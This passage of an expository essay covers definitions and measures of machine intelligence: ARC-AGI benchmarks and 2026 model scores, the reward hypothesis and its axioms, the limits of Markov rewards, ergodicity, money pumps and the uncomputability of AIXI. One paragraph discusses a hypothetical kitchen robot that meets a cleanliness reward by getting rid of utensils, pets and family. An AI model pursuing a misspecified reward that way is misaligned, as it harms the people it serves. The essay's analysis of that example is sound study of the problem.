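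Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks. For each task, his formula takes the difficulty of generalising from the system's experience to what the task demands, and divides it by the sum of the system's relevant built-in knowledge and its experience. It then averages the results over all the tasks, giving more weight to more valuable tasks and to higher levels of skill. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) simplifies this to the speed of acquiring skills divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure needed to acquire them.

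Suppose two programs play an unfamiliar game equally well after ten attempts. One has practised on a million similar games and the other has never played a game before. They have the same skill, but by Chollet's definition the second is much more intelligent.

A table that pairs each position in the game with a move contains only the finished skill. A policy that takes the whole history as input also includes how the agent's play improves over the ten attempts, but not what the designers built in or how the agent trained beforehand. The same policy could belong to a fast learner or to a table whose author wrote in clumsy early moves followed by better ones. To apply Chollet's formula, one has to know where the policy came from.

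Bennett (2022) points out in *Computable Artificial General Intelligence* that a lookup table can mimic any skill if its author has enough memory and foreknowledge, but it fails as soon as someone adds an environment that its entries don't cover. Bennett compares this to the difference between memorising a set of chess games and working out the rules. A tester can therefore expose a table by adding new environments, unless the table covers everything, which no real table does.

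Chollet also rejects Legg and Hutter's single scale for all possible agents. He argues that any measure must be limited to a particular range of tasks, and that for now the only sensible choice is the range that matters to humans. Human intelligence is specialised. People are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb at finding the longest route.

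Legg and Hutter object to definitions that include efficiency. The two approaches can rank the same agents in opposite orders. A slow learner that eventually masters almost everything may have a higher universal intelligence than a fast learner that never masters much. In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker doubts that intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, but finds it hard to deny that such efficiency is a sign of intelligence.

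### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet designed a test to go with his definition, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The tasks rely only on knowledge that Chollet believes people are born with, such as that objects persist and that some things pursue goals. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the private tasks scored 97% and 98%. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025, and each of its tasks was solved by at least two members of the public.

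The newest version replaces the grid puzzles with simple video games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The designers made the 110 private games harder than the 25 public ones and deliberately different from them.

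Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them completed. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore does not mean a typical person can solve them all. The human baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it. To score an agent on a level, the foundation divides the baseline by the agent's number of actions and squares the result, so an agent that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and an agent that matches the baseline on every level scores 100%.

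When the foundation launched the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists how quickly this changed:

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 | September 2026 | 99.95% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | 99.1% |
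| GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | 100% |

The last three models also scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and between 93% and 96% on ARC-AGI-2. Some smaller models remain far behind on the games. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, scored 5.8% in October.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a run in which GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The model also kept notes in a shorthand it invented, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. The notes are evidence about the process as well as the result, and they look like the work of a system figuring out rules.

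The same model can get very different scores depending on the harness, the software that connects it to the game. Astra's best score was 62.7% with a standard harness, which kept only the notes the model chose to write, and 99.9% with one that preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes an earlier dispute about this. OpenAI blamed GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on a harness that discarded its reasoning after every action, while ARC Prize defended a standard setup as the fairest comparison. Changing what the system remembers changes its policy, so each score measures the model and harness together.

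A harness can also contain the intelligence of the people who designed it. Researchers at Duke University designed one around a few public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but the score stayed at 0% on a different game. The foundation also published a program that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying recorded human moves. This is a working version of Block's table. It fits on an ordinary computer because the games always respond in the same way to the same moves, so it needs only one list of moves per game. The recordings are useless in a new game, so the official scores come from private games.

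Because the games were private, the late-2026 scores are very unlikely to come from stored answers, but this doesn't establish how much relevant training the models had. The foundation believes that earlier models had seen a great deal of material like ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, for instance, used the right colours for the numbers in a task without being told which number stood for which colour. The ARC-AGI-3 score counts actions within the game, but not previous training, built-in knowledge or computation. By ARC Prize's figures, Astra's 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, against about $13 for a human participant. By late 2026, the best models could learn these games in fewer moves than most people. Whether they are also more intelligent in Chollet's sense depends on the training, knowledge and computation they used, which can't be worked out from their moves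 alone.

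## Whether every goal is a matter of maximising expected return

Legg and Hutter's score and the ARC-AGI tests both assume that a number can measure how well an agent is doing. Richard Sutton stated the most general version of this assumption in 2004. His reward hypothesis is that everything we mean by goals and purposes "can be well thought of" as maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward, which the agent receives at each step. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) combines this with the computer scientist John McCarthy's description of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If both are right, an agent that can maximise any reward can achieve any goal, and solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI.

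### Whether reward is enough

The reward hypothesis is about what goals are. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) makes the bolder proposal that an agent in a rich environment will develop perception, memory, language and the other abilities we associate with intelligence because it needs them to maximise its reward. For example, a squirrel that tries to minimise its hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them, and bluff so that other squirrels don't steal them.

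Their main evidence is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing. Earlier researchers had treated openings, shapes, tactics and endgames as separate problems. AlphaZero became good at all of them without a separate goal for each, and it discovered new opening sequences. This shows that one simple reward can produce many skills within a game, but it is a conjecture that richer environments would produce all the other abilities that make up intelligence.

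Glukhov's *Reward is not enough* (2022) objects to another of Silver and colleagues' examples, a kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness. They expect it to learn enough language to predict messes and enough social skill to persuade children to make fewer. Glukhov replies that it could instead get rid of the utensils, the pets and the family, so a person would have to tell it beforehand what not to do. This is a good reason to worry about rewards that miss what designers meant. But doing that would also take a great deal of perception and planning, so the example doesn't count against the claim that maximising reward produces intelligence.

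Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept that agents maximise reward but deny that a single number is enough. Suppose a delivery robot can take three routes. One scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, another scores 0 for speed and 10 for safety, and a balanced route scores 4 for both. No weighting of speed and safety gives the balanced route the highest average, because one of the other routes always averages at least 5. But an owner who cares most about a route's lower score would choose the balanced one.

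Vamplew and colleagues recommend giving the agent a separate reward for each objective. But in this case the owner could use the lower of the two scores as the reward. That is still a single number, so the example shows only that weighted averages are too limited.

They have a better argument about learning. An agent that tracks speed and safety separately can adjust at once if its owner's priorities change, while an agent that has seen only the total has to learn again. They also point out that animals have separate systems for hunger, thirst and pain, even though evolution selects for reproduction alone. The forum post *Reward Is Not Enough* gives the example of a songbird. A reward for singing well can teach the bird to sing, but the bird also has to decide how much time to spend practising instead of foraging. Under that reward, a beginner would earn little by practising, although it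 needs the practice most.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, distinguish between rewards that define a task and "bread crumbs" that help an agent learn it. The songbird needs better rewards of the second kind, which is a problem for anyone who trains agents with a single signal, but the reward hypothesis requires only a number that correctly defines the goal.

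### From preferences to rewards

To find out which goals a reward can define, one needs a way of describing goals that doesn't already mention reward. Bowling and colleagues describe a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, and between lotteries that produce one history or another. They start from a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which has four axioms:

- **Completeness.** Given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
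- **Transitivity.** An agent that likes apples at least as much as bananas, and bananas at least as much as chocolate, likes apples at least as much as chocolate.
- **Independence.** An agent that prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to a toss of the same coin between a banana and chocolate.
- **Continuity.** If an agent prefers apples to bananas and bananas to chocolate, there are some odds at which a lottery between an apple and chocolate is exactly as good as a banana.

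The theorem states that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. For example, if an apple has a utility of 1 and chocolate has a utility of 0, and the agent is indifferent between a banana and a gamble with a 70% chance of an apple and a 30% chance of chocolate, the banana has a utility of 0.7. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature.

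This utility belongs to a whole history, while rewards arrive one step at a time. An easy way to convert utility into rewards is to reward the agent at every step by the change in utility. If the latest step raises the utility of the history from 3 to 5, the reward is 2. With the starting utility set to zero, the total reward always equals the utility of the history so far. But whoever calculates these rewards may have to remember everything that has happened, and Bowling and colleagues warn that this may be too much for any agent or observer with limited memory.

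Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences correspond to a Markov reward exactly when they satisfy a fifth axiom as well, temporal γ-indifference. The utility of a history that begins with the event t and continues with h then has the form

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

Here r(t) is the reward for the event, and γ(t), a number between 0 and 1, is how much the history after it counts. The event can make what follows count for less, but it must do so by the same factor for every possible continuation.

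The axiom is easiest to understand without discounting, when γ(t) is always 1. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent goes on holiday or spends the week at work, and the agent must add a dentist's appointment to one of the two outcomes. The axiom requires the agent to be indifferent between the two choices. If the holiday is worth 5, the week at work 2 and the appointment −1, the average is 3 either way. Someone who feels that a trip to the dentist spoils a holiday but not a working week violates the axiom.

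Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, had already derived a similar formula from the assumption that an earlier event never changes which of two continuations is better. They needed a stronger assumption to get a plain sum of rewards. In both papers the factor can vary from one event to the next, so the axioms alone don't justify the constant discount factor that most theorists use.

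### The contested axioms

The mathematician Robert Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. It rules out gaps in an agent's preferences, which are different from indifference. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, illustrates the difference in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). An agent that is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer either pot if someone adds a dollar to it. But an agent that can't decide between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to decide when the egg comes with an extra dollar.

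An agent forced to choose between two options it can't rank might choose arbitrarily. A single arbitrary choice looks the same as one based on a preference, so it doesn't show that the agent has one. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) points out that the standard economic method of inferring preferences from choices assumes completeness, meaning that the agent either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. This assumption rules out gaps in the agent's preferences.

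*An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026) explains that, without completeness, a family of utility functions can replace the single one. Suppose one function rates the egg at 10 and the album at 5, and another rates the egg at 5 and the album at 10. The agent prefers one option to another only if every function rates it higher, so it prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone but has no preference between either of these and the album. No single expected return represents these preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that safe AI systems ought to have such gaps in their preferences.

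Transitivity is less controversial as a standard for rational goals, but people don't always meet it. Experiments on choice under uncertainty in *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) found departures from both completeness and transitivity, and the paper notes that most theories relax only one of the two. Bowling and colleagues argue that irrational behaviour is not evidence of irrational goals, because people can be bad at pursuing what they want.

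Independence rules out some goals that seem sensible. In a case adapted from Bowling and colleagues, the owner of a driverless taxi wants it to earn as much as possible, provided that its average safety score is not negative. The fast route earns 1 and scores −1 for safety, while the slow route earns 0 and scores +1.

| Plan | Average earnings | Average safety | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: toss a coin between fast and slow | 0.5 | 0 | yes |
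| B: always fast | 1 | −1 | no |
| Half the time A, otherwise slow | 0.25 | 0.5 | yes |
| Half the time B, otherwise slow | 0.5 | 0 | yes |

The owner prefers A to B because B is not allowed. When the taxi takes the slow route half the time anyway, the owner prefers the version with B because it earns more. Under independence, the added slow trips should not change the preference.

Absolute priorities conflict with continuity. If no improvement in speed could justify any increase in the risk of a death, then no odds balance the two. Vamplew and colleagues observe that no single number can represent such an ordering. With finitely many states and actions, a large enough penalty for deaths still yields the same best policy, but it ranks some gambles differently than the absolute priority does.

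Bowling and colleagues conclude that, for Markov rewards, the reward hypothesis holds for exactly the goals that satisfy the five axioms. This settles the mathematical question, but not whether people should want their goals to satisfy the axioms. An owner who regards the safety limit as shorthand for a trade-off can replace it by giving each unit of safety a weight in the reward, and so keep the hypothesis. An owner who means it as a limit on the average has a goal that expected return can't express. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the hypothesis among the field's implicit assumptions and recommends relaxing it.

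### A task that no Markov reward expresses

Abel and colleagues prove that there are very simple tasks that no Markov reward can express. In a concrete version of one of their examples, an agent walks back and forth between two rooms and presses either a red or a blue button each time it enters a room. The state is the room it is in. The agent's task is to press different colours in the two rooms, and it doesn't matter which colour goes with which room.

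There are four policies that always press the same button in the same room: red–red, red–blue, blue–red and blue–blue. Suppose a reward function assigns a number r₁ to each button in room 1 and a number r₂ to each button in room 2. Starting in room 1, with discount factor γ, a policy that presses x in room 1 and y in room 2 has a return of

V(x, y) = [r₁(x) + γ · r₂(y)] / (1 − γ²)

Each room makes its own separate contribution, so it follows that

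V(red, blue) + V(blue, red) = V(red, red) + V(blue, blue)

because each side contains both colours in both rooms. If red–blue and blue–red both have the highest possible return, M, the left side is 2M. Neither policy on the right can have a return above M, so both must have exactly M. All four policies are therefore optimal, including the two that fail the task.

The same result holds however the agent moves between the rooms, as long as it visits both no matter which buttons it presses. If red–blue and blue–red are both optimal, then red and blue must both be best actions in each room. Any policy that takes a best action in every state is optimal, so red–red and blue–blue are optimal too.

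*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) generalises this. For any Markov reward, each state has a fixed set of best actions, and the optimal policies are those that choose only from these sets, in any combination. So no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy, because if all three are best actions, always playing rock is also optimal. Nor can a Markov reward express the goal of moving across a grid in a single direction of the agent's choice, because policies that combine directions would also be optimal.

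A reward can express more tasks if the acceptable policies don't all need the same return. If the task is to press red in at least one room, a reward of 1 for every red press gives blue–blue a lower return than all three acceptable policies. But no reward can express the task of pressing different colours in the two rooms. The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to the same total as those of the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable policies can't both have higher returns than both unacceptable ones.

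Abel and colleagues also tested random sets of acceptable policies in small simulated environments, most with four states and three actions. Nearly every setting included some tasks that no Markov reward could express, and these were more common when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Their algorithm can efficiently determine whether a suitable reward exists and find one if it does.

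### Adding memory to the state

The two-room problem disappears if the state also includes the colour of the last button the agent pressed. The reward can then be 1 for pressing a different colour from last time and 0 for pressing the same one. The first press can be either colour, but after that the agent gets the maximum reward only by alternating colours. Since it also alternates rooms, it always presses one colour in one room and the other colour in the other, so the two acceptable patterns are the only optimal ones.

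Bowling and colleagues point out that without this memory, the task violates their fifth axiom. After the agent presses red in room 1, blue is better in room 2, but after it presses blue, red is better. An earlier event can shrink the difference between two continuations by a factor between 0 and 1, but no such factor can reverse it.

Memory also helps with some attitudes to risk. In another example by Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses 0 or 1 to add to it. If it always chooses 1, its total averages 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of what it received always gives a total of 1. A designer who judges behaviour by the average minus more than twice the variance will prefer the constant total. The agent must remember what it received to achieve this, and a reward that depends on both numbers can encourage it to do so.

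The severity of the limit therefore depends on what the state includes. If the state is the entire history, a reward can express any goal that satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. But histories never recur, which makes learning much harder. In practice a designer has to find the few facts about the past that matter for the goal, such as the colour of one button.

### Expected value and growth over time

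The physicist Ole Peters objects to the use of expected values themselves. In one example, a gambler's wealth rises by 50% if a fair coin lands heads and falls by 40% if it lands tails. On average, each round multiplies wealth by (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05, a gain of 5%. But over a long sequence about half the tosses are tails, and one head and one tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The typical factor per round is the square root of 0.9, or about 0.95, a loss of 5%.

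After two rounds, a gambler who started with $100 has $225, $90, $90 or $36, with equal probability. The average is $110.25, although three of the four outcomes are losses. After 100 rounds the average is about $13,000, but the median is 52 cents, and only about 14% of gamblers are ahead. A few very lucky gamblers account for most of the average.

Peters (2019), in *The ergodicity problem in economics*, argues that economists have confused two kinds of average. Expected value is an average over many gamblers who play at the same time, while a real person plays one round after another and can't share in the others' luck. The two averages agree only for processes that physicists call ergodic, and this gamble is not ergodic. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) notes that an agent that values money in proportion to its amount will accept the gamble every time, even though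 over many rounds its wealth will almost certainly shrink by about 5% per round.

*Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (Peters and Gell-Mann, 2014) proposes judging gambles by how fast they make wealth grow over time. This requires knowing how gains and losses accumulate, but not how much the gambler enjoys money. The gambler should maximise the expected logarithm of wealth when gains and losses multiply, as in the coin toss, and expected wealth when they add up.

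The usual reply is that expected utility theory does not require people to value money in proportion to its amount. Economists have long used the logarithm of wealth as a utility function for people who dislike risk. Collins, in *ergodicity economics a primer*, applies it to a gambler with $100 who is offered an equal chance of ending up with $150 or $60. Keeping the money has a utility of ln(100), about 4.61, while the gamble has an expected utility of ½ · ln(150) + ½ · ln(60), about 4.55, so the gambler should refuse. Peters's paper *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox* (2010) shows that the growth rate over time equals the expected change in logarithmic utility. A participant in the forum discussion *Meetup Notes* suspects that Peters's argument begs the question, because anyone who aims to maximise the growth rate has already chosen logarithmic utility.

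The reply succeeds as a defence of maximising expected return, because the gamble shows only that money can be the wrong reward. If the reward for each round is instead the change in the logarithm of wealth, heads gives about +0.41 and tails about −0.51. The expected reward is then about −0.05, so refusing is better. Under the same reward, a smaller bet is better than refusing. A gambler who stakes a quarter of her wealth each round gains 12.5% or loses 10%, and her wealth typically grows by 0.6% per round.

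Peters still disagrees with conventional economists, because he attributes the logarithm to the way wealth grows and they attribute it to a person's taste for risk. If a person switched to bets whose gains and losses add rather than multiply, she would stop using the logarithm under Peters and Gell-Mann's rule, but would keep using it if it reflected a fixed taste for risk.

### Whether every policy maximises something

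Every policy is optimal for some reward function, such as one that gives the agent 1 whenever it does what the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. If the policy depends on the history, the reward must too. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) observes that even an "agent" that does nothing maximises a utility function, one that assigns the highest utility to doing nothing.

This is consistent with the limit Abel and colleagues proved. A Markov reward can make either red–blue or blue–red the only optimal policy, but it can't make both optimal without making others optimal too. The limit applies to tasks that several policies satisfy, whereas the triviality objection concerns only one policy at a time.

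In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales shows that the objection covers even behaviour that looks plainly irrational. He describes an agent that pays a penny to exchange an apple for a banana, another to exchange the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. The agent seems to have wasted three pennies, but it got exactly what it wanted if it wanted a banana at time 1, a carrot at time 2 and an apple at time 3. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) similarly warns that any behaviour can be described as maximising expected utility if utility is assigned to whole histories of actions.

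Describing an agent as maximising expected return therefore doesn't constrain its behaviour unless we limit which rewards are allowed. One way to do this is to fix the reward before looking at the behaviour. Legg and Hutter make the reward part of each environment, so an agent that does nothing scores only in environments that reward doing nothing. Silver and colleagues concede that, for any behaviour, some reward can produce it. They say their hypothesis is meant to be much stronger, because they expect a wide range of abilities to emerge from a reward defined without reference to those abilities.

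Economists instead limit what utility can depend on. Suppose apples and oranges cost $1 each, and a shopper with $7 buys 3 apples and 4 oranges, although 5 apples and 2 oranges would have cost the same. Later, when apples cost $2 and the shopper has $12, the shopper buys 5 apples and 2 oranges, although 3 apples and 4 oranges would have left $2 for more fruit. If utility depends only on the amounts of fruit, and more fruit is always better, no utility function explains both choices, because 3 apples and 4 oranges would have to be at least as good as 5 apples and 2 oranges, and also worse.

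*Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes testing AI models in this way. The test relies on Afriat's theorem, under which choices within a budget are consistent with maximising a utility function if and only if they contain no contradictions of this sort. A tester only needs to check whether the model's choices are consistent with each other, and doesn't need to know the right answers. If the utility function could also depend on the date or on the prices, the shopper above would pass the test.

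Bales suggests forecasting what future AI systems will do by looking for limits in how developers train them, or by assuming that their utility functions will be fairly simple. He admits that this makes the theory less appealing, because it had seemed to allow predictions from very few assumptions, and much of the information now comes from assumptions about the systems' preferences. *Math for AI safety* (2026) says that a theory that could predict an agent's effective utility function from its training would be "an important advance".

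### Money pumps

Some theorists argue that a capable agent will end up satisfying the axioms whatever its original goals were, because violating them is expensive. Suppose an agent prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana and an apple to a carrot, at any time. A trader could charge it a penny for each exchange and lead it around the cycle again and again. This is called a money pump. Bales traces the argument about AI to Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and divides it into three premises:

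1. For each of the four axioms, a trader could inflict a guaranteed loss on an agent that violates it.
2. Highly capable AI systems will not be open to this kind of exploitation.
3. Knowing that a system acts as if it maximises expected utility helps people predict what it will do.

Bales rejects all three. The third premise is false for the reason just given, since every possible action maximises some utility function.

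The first premise fails for continuity. An agent that gives absolute priority to avoiding some disaster will pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of it, a 0.01% risk, or any smaller risk. Even if this seems excessive, the agent gets something it values for its penny, so it does not face a guaranteed loss.

EJT argues that the first premise also fails for completeness. Suppose an agent has a Fabergé egg and a dollar, and has no preference between these and its wedding album. It might trade them for the album, and then trade the album for the egg alone, leaving it a dollar worse off. But its preferences don't force it to make both trades, and it can protect itself by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, it would refuse the egg alone and keep the album.

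EJT shows that this rule never requires the agent to act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can plan ahead. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* reports that Petersen (2023) worked out a rule of this kind more formally. EJT adds that the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for the other axioms, which are the best known, assume completeness. Those arguments therefore don't apply to an agent that can safely have gaps in its preferences.

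Bales suspects that the argument for completeness works if the aim is only to model an AI system's behaviour, but he doesn't defend this in detail. The disagreement matters less for the rest of his case, because the argument for continuity fails, and that is enough to defeat the first premise. He suggests that theorists could still assume continuity to keep their models simple, or use models that don't require it.

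As for the second premise, Bales points out that successful organisations can have exploitable preferences. Suppose a company's board has three members. Alice prefers X to Y to Z, Bob prefers Y to Z to X, and Carol prefers Z to X to Y. By majority vote, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, which is a cycle. Many boards still decide by majority vote in a very competitive environment, presumably because the danger of exploitation is small or the benefits of voting are larger.

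An agent loses to a money pump only if a trader knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and has the right goods to offer. A trader who wants to take advantage of an agent can also lie to it or use better information about the market, and satisfying the axioms doesn't protect against either. Developers might do better to teach the system about finance. Maximising expected utility exactly also takes too much computation for a system that represents the world in detail, though such a system might manage an approximation.

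Despite these objections, Bales accepts the weaker conclusion that competition and training may push AI systems closer to maximising expected utility, especially in situations that arise often or in which someone is likely to exploit them. How close they will get depends on the advantages and disadvantages of getting closer, which nobody has measured.

*Math for AI safety* still presents the money pump as a reason to expect agents to maximise utility, though it calls the assumption of unlimited computation a serious drawback. It also gives the more practical reason that developers mostly train AI agents by reinforcement learning, with a numerical reward for their actions. That reason applies to agents people are building now, whether or not a trader could exploit them. But it supports only a claim about what training rewards, and an agent can earn high rewards in training without perfectly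 maximising anything.

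## Why the best possible agent cannot be computed

Under Legg and Hutter's definition, the most intelligent possible agent is AIXI. Its policy is a precisely defined function from histories to actions, but no program can compute that function.

### How AIXI chooses an action

AIXI does not know which environment it is in. It chooses each action as follows:

1. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world.
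2. It gives each hypothesis μ a starting weight of 2^(−K(μ)), the same weight as in the universal intelligence score.
3. After every observation and reward, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability of what just happened under that hypothesis, and then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule.
4. For each available action, it considers every observation and reward that might follow, every action it could take next, and so on into the future. It averages over what the environment might do, using the current weights, and assumes that it will always choose its own best action.
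5. It takes the action with the highest expected return.

For an agent that lives for m steps, the first choice in a single formula is

a₁ = arg max Σ max Σ … max Σ (r₁ + … + r_m) · ξ(e₁ … e_m | a₁ … a_m)

Each "max" runs over the agent's next action, and each Σ runs over the next percept e, which consists of an observation and a reward r. "Arg max" means the action that achieves the maximum. The function ξ is the weighted sum of all the hypotheses.

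Suppose there were only two hypotheses, with complexities of 3 and 5 bits. Their weights of 1/8 and 1/32 rescale to probabilities of 80% and 20%. Under both hypotheses, pulling the left lever gives a reward of 0.5. Pulling the right lever gives a reward of 0 under the simpler hypothesis and 1 under the more complex one, so an agent could find out which hypothesis is true by pulling it once.

| Steps left | Expected return from always pulling left | Expected return from trying right first |
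|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 5.6 |

AIXI tries the right-hand lever when it has five or more steps left, although it will probably get nothing for that pull. Genewein and colleagues explain that AIXI needs no separate rule for exploring, because it explores whenever it expects the information to increase its total reward.

AIXI is the best agent on average over all environments, but not in every one. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner points to twenty $10 notes, one after another, and asks "Yes or no?" A player who answers "yes" gets the note. By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player has learned to say "yes", but this time the questioner shoots anyone who does. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say "no" and survive.

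Some goals have no best policy. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step k gives a reward of 1 − 1/k. Waiting one more step before pressing always gives a higher reward, but never pressing gives none. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which replaces AIXI's rewards with a utility function over whole histories, therefore requires the function to be continuous. Continuity means that events far enough in the future can change the utility only slightly. Discounting bounded rewards has the same effect.

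### Why the weights cannot be computed

Suppose a program could calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of any string. A second program could then go through all strings in order, calculate the complexity of each, and print the first one with complexity above a million bits. Such a string must exist, because there are infinitely many strings but only finitely many programs of a million bits or fewer.

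If this second program, including the calculator inside it, is 100,000 bits long, it prints a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction. A longer calculator does not avoid the contradiction, because the programmer can raise the target from a million to a trillion, which takes only a few more bits to write down. The argument also applies to environments, because Legg and Hutter number all the computable environments and define the complexity of each as the complexity of its number.

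A program can still approximate a string's complexity from above. It runs all short programs in parallel and lowers its estimate whenever a shorter program prints the string. The estimate eventually reaches the true value, but nobody can tell when. As the estimate falls, the corresponding weight rises, so the program approximates the weight from below.

This does not yet prove that AIXI's actions are uncomputable, because an agent may not need exact weights. With ten steps left in the lever example, trying the right-hand lever is best whenever the more complex hypothesis has a probability above about 9%, so a rough estimate is enough. Perhaps a program could find all of AIXI's actions without calculating the weights.

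### An environment that defeats a given program

For any deterministic computable policy π that chooses between two actions, up and down, one can build an environment in which π does as badly as possible. The observation is always empty. At each step k, the environment runs a copy of π on the history so far to find out which action π would take. The agent receives a reward of 2^(−k) if it takes the other action and 0 otherwise.

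This environment is computable because it consists of π and a few extra instructions. The rewards 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on never add up to more than 1, so the environment counts towards universal intelligence. An agent that follows π earns 0, and an agent that always does the opposite of π earns 1.

π fails even if it learns from experience. Suppose it repeats an action that has just earned a reward and switches after one that has not. It starts with up and earns nothing, switches to down and earns nothing, and keeps alternating forever, because the environment calculates each switch in advance. Acting at random helps only partly, because the environment can calculate the probabilities and reward whichever action is less likely, so π earns at most about half of the available reward on average.

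The environment's complexity is at most K(π) + c, where K(π) is the complexity of the policy and c is the length of the extra instructions. Its weight is therefore at least 2^(−K(π) − c), and π loses at least this much of the universal intelligence score there. If c is 100 bits, the guaranteed loss is about 10^(−90) for a 200-bit policy and 2^(−1,000,100) for a million-bit policy. The guaranteed loss shrinks as the policy gets more complex, and even for a simple policy the loss from this one environment is negligible.

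Another step is needed to show that AIXI itself is uncomputable, because a policy that does the opposite of π might lose more in other environments than it gains in this one. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, supply it with a similar environment:

1. Suppose a program could compute AIXI's policy. There would then be a computable environment that pays nothing as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and pays 1 at every step after the agent first does something else.
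2. In this environment AIXI earns nothing. It learns to predict the results of its own actions, so the return it expects from continuing falls towards zero.
3. The environment is also one of AIXI's hypotheses. It predicts everything AIXI sees with certainty, so its weight never falls below its starting value, w.
4. AIXI therefore expects a return of at least w from doing something else. Once it expects less than w from continuing, it must change its behaviour. But by assumption it never does, so no program can compute its policy.

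The proof works for every reference machine, the universal Turing machine used to measure the length of programs. Because AIXI is incomputable and all its hypotheses about the world are computable, none of them can contain AIXI itself.

### Powerful predictors have to be complex

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg had already used the same kind of construction for programs that predict the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s. For any such program, one can generate a sequence in which each digit is the opposite of what the program predicts. The sequence is more complex than the program by at most a constant.

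A predictor that can eventually learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits must itself have a complexity of roughly n bits, even with unlimited time and data. A simple predictor can still succeed on some very complex sequences. For example, one that always predicts 0 will eventually be right about a sequence that starts with a trillion random digits and continues with zeros.

Predictors that powerful exist. Such a predictor stores the number of programs of up to n bits that generate endless sequences. It runs all programs of up to n bits until that many have produced enough digits, ignores the rest, and predicts with one that matches the sequence so far. The number takes only slightly more than n bits to write down, but no general procedure can find it.

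Legg also proves that, beyond some level of complexity, mathematicians can't prove that any particular predictor is this powerful. If such a proof existed, a short program could search through all possible proofs, find it and print the predictor, which no program that short can do. Legg puts the threshold at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of axioms. He concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. He extends both results to agents that learn from reward, because these agents have to predict the rewards of their actions.

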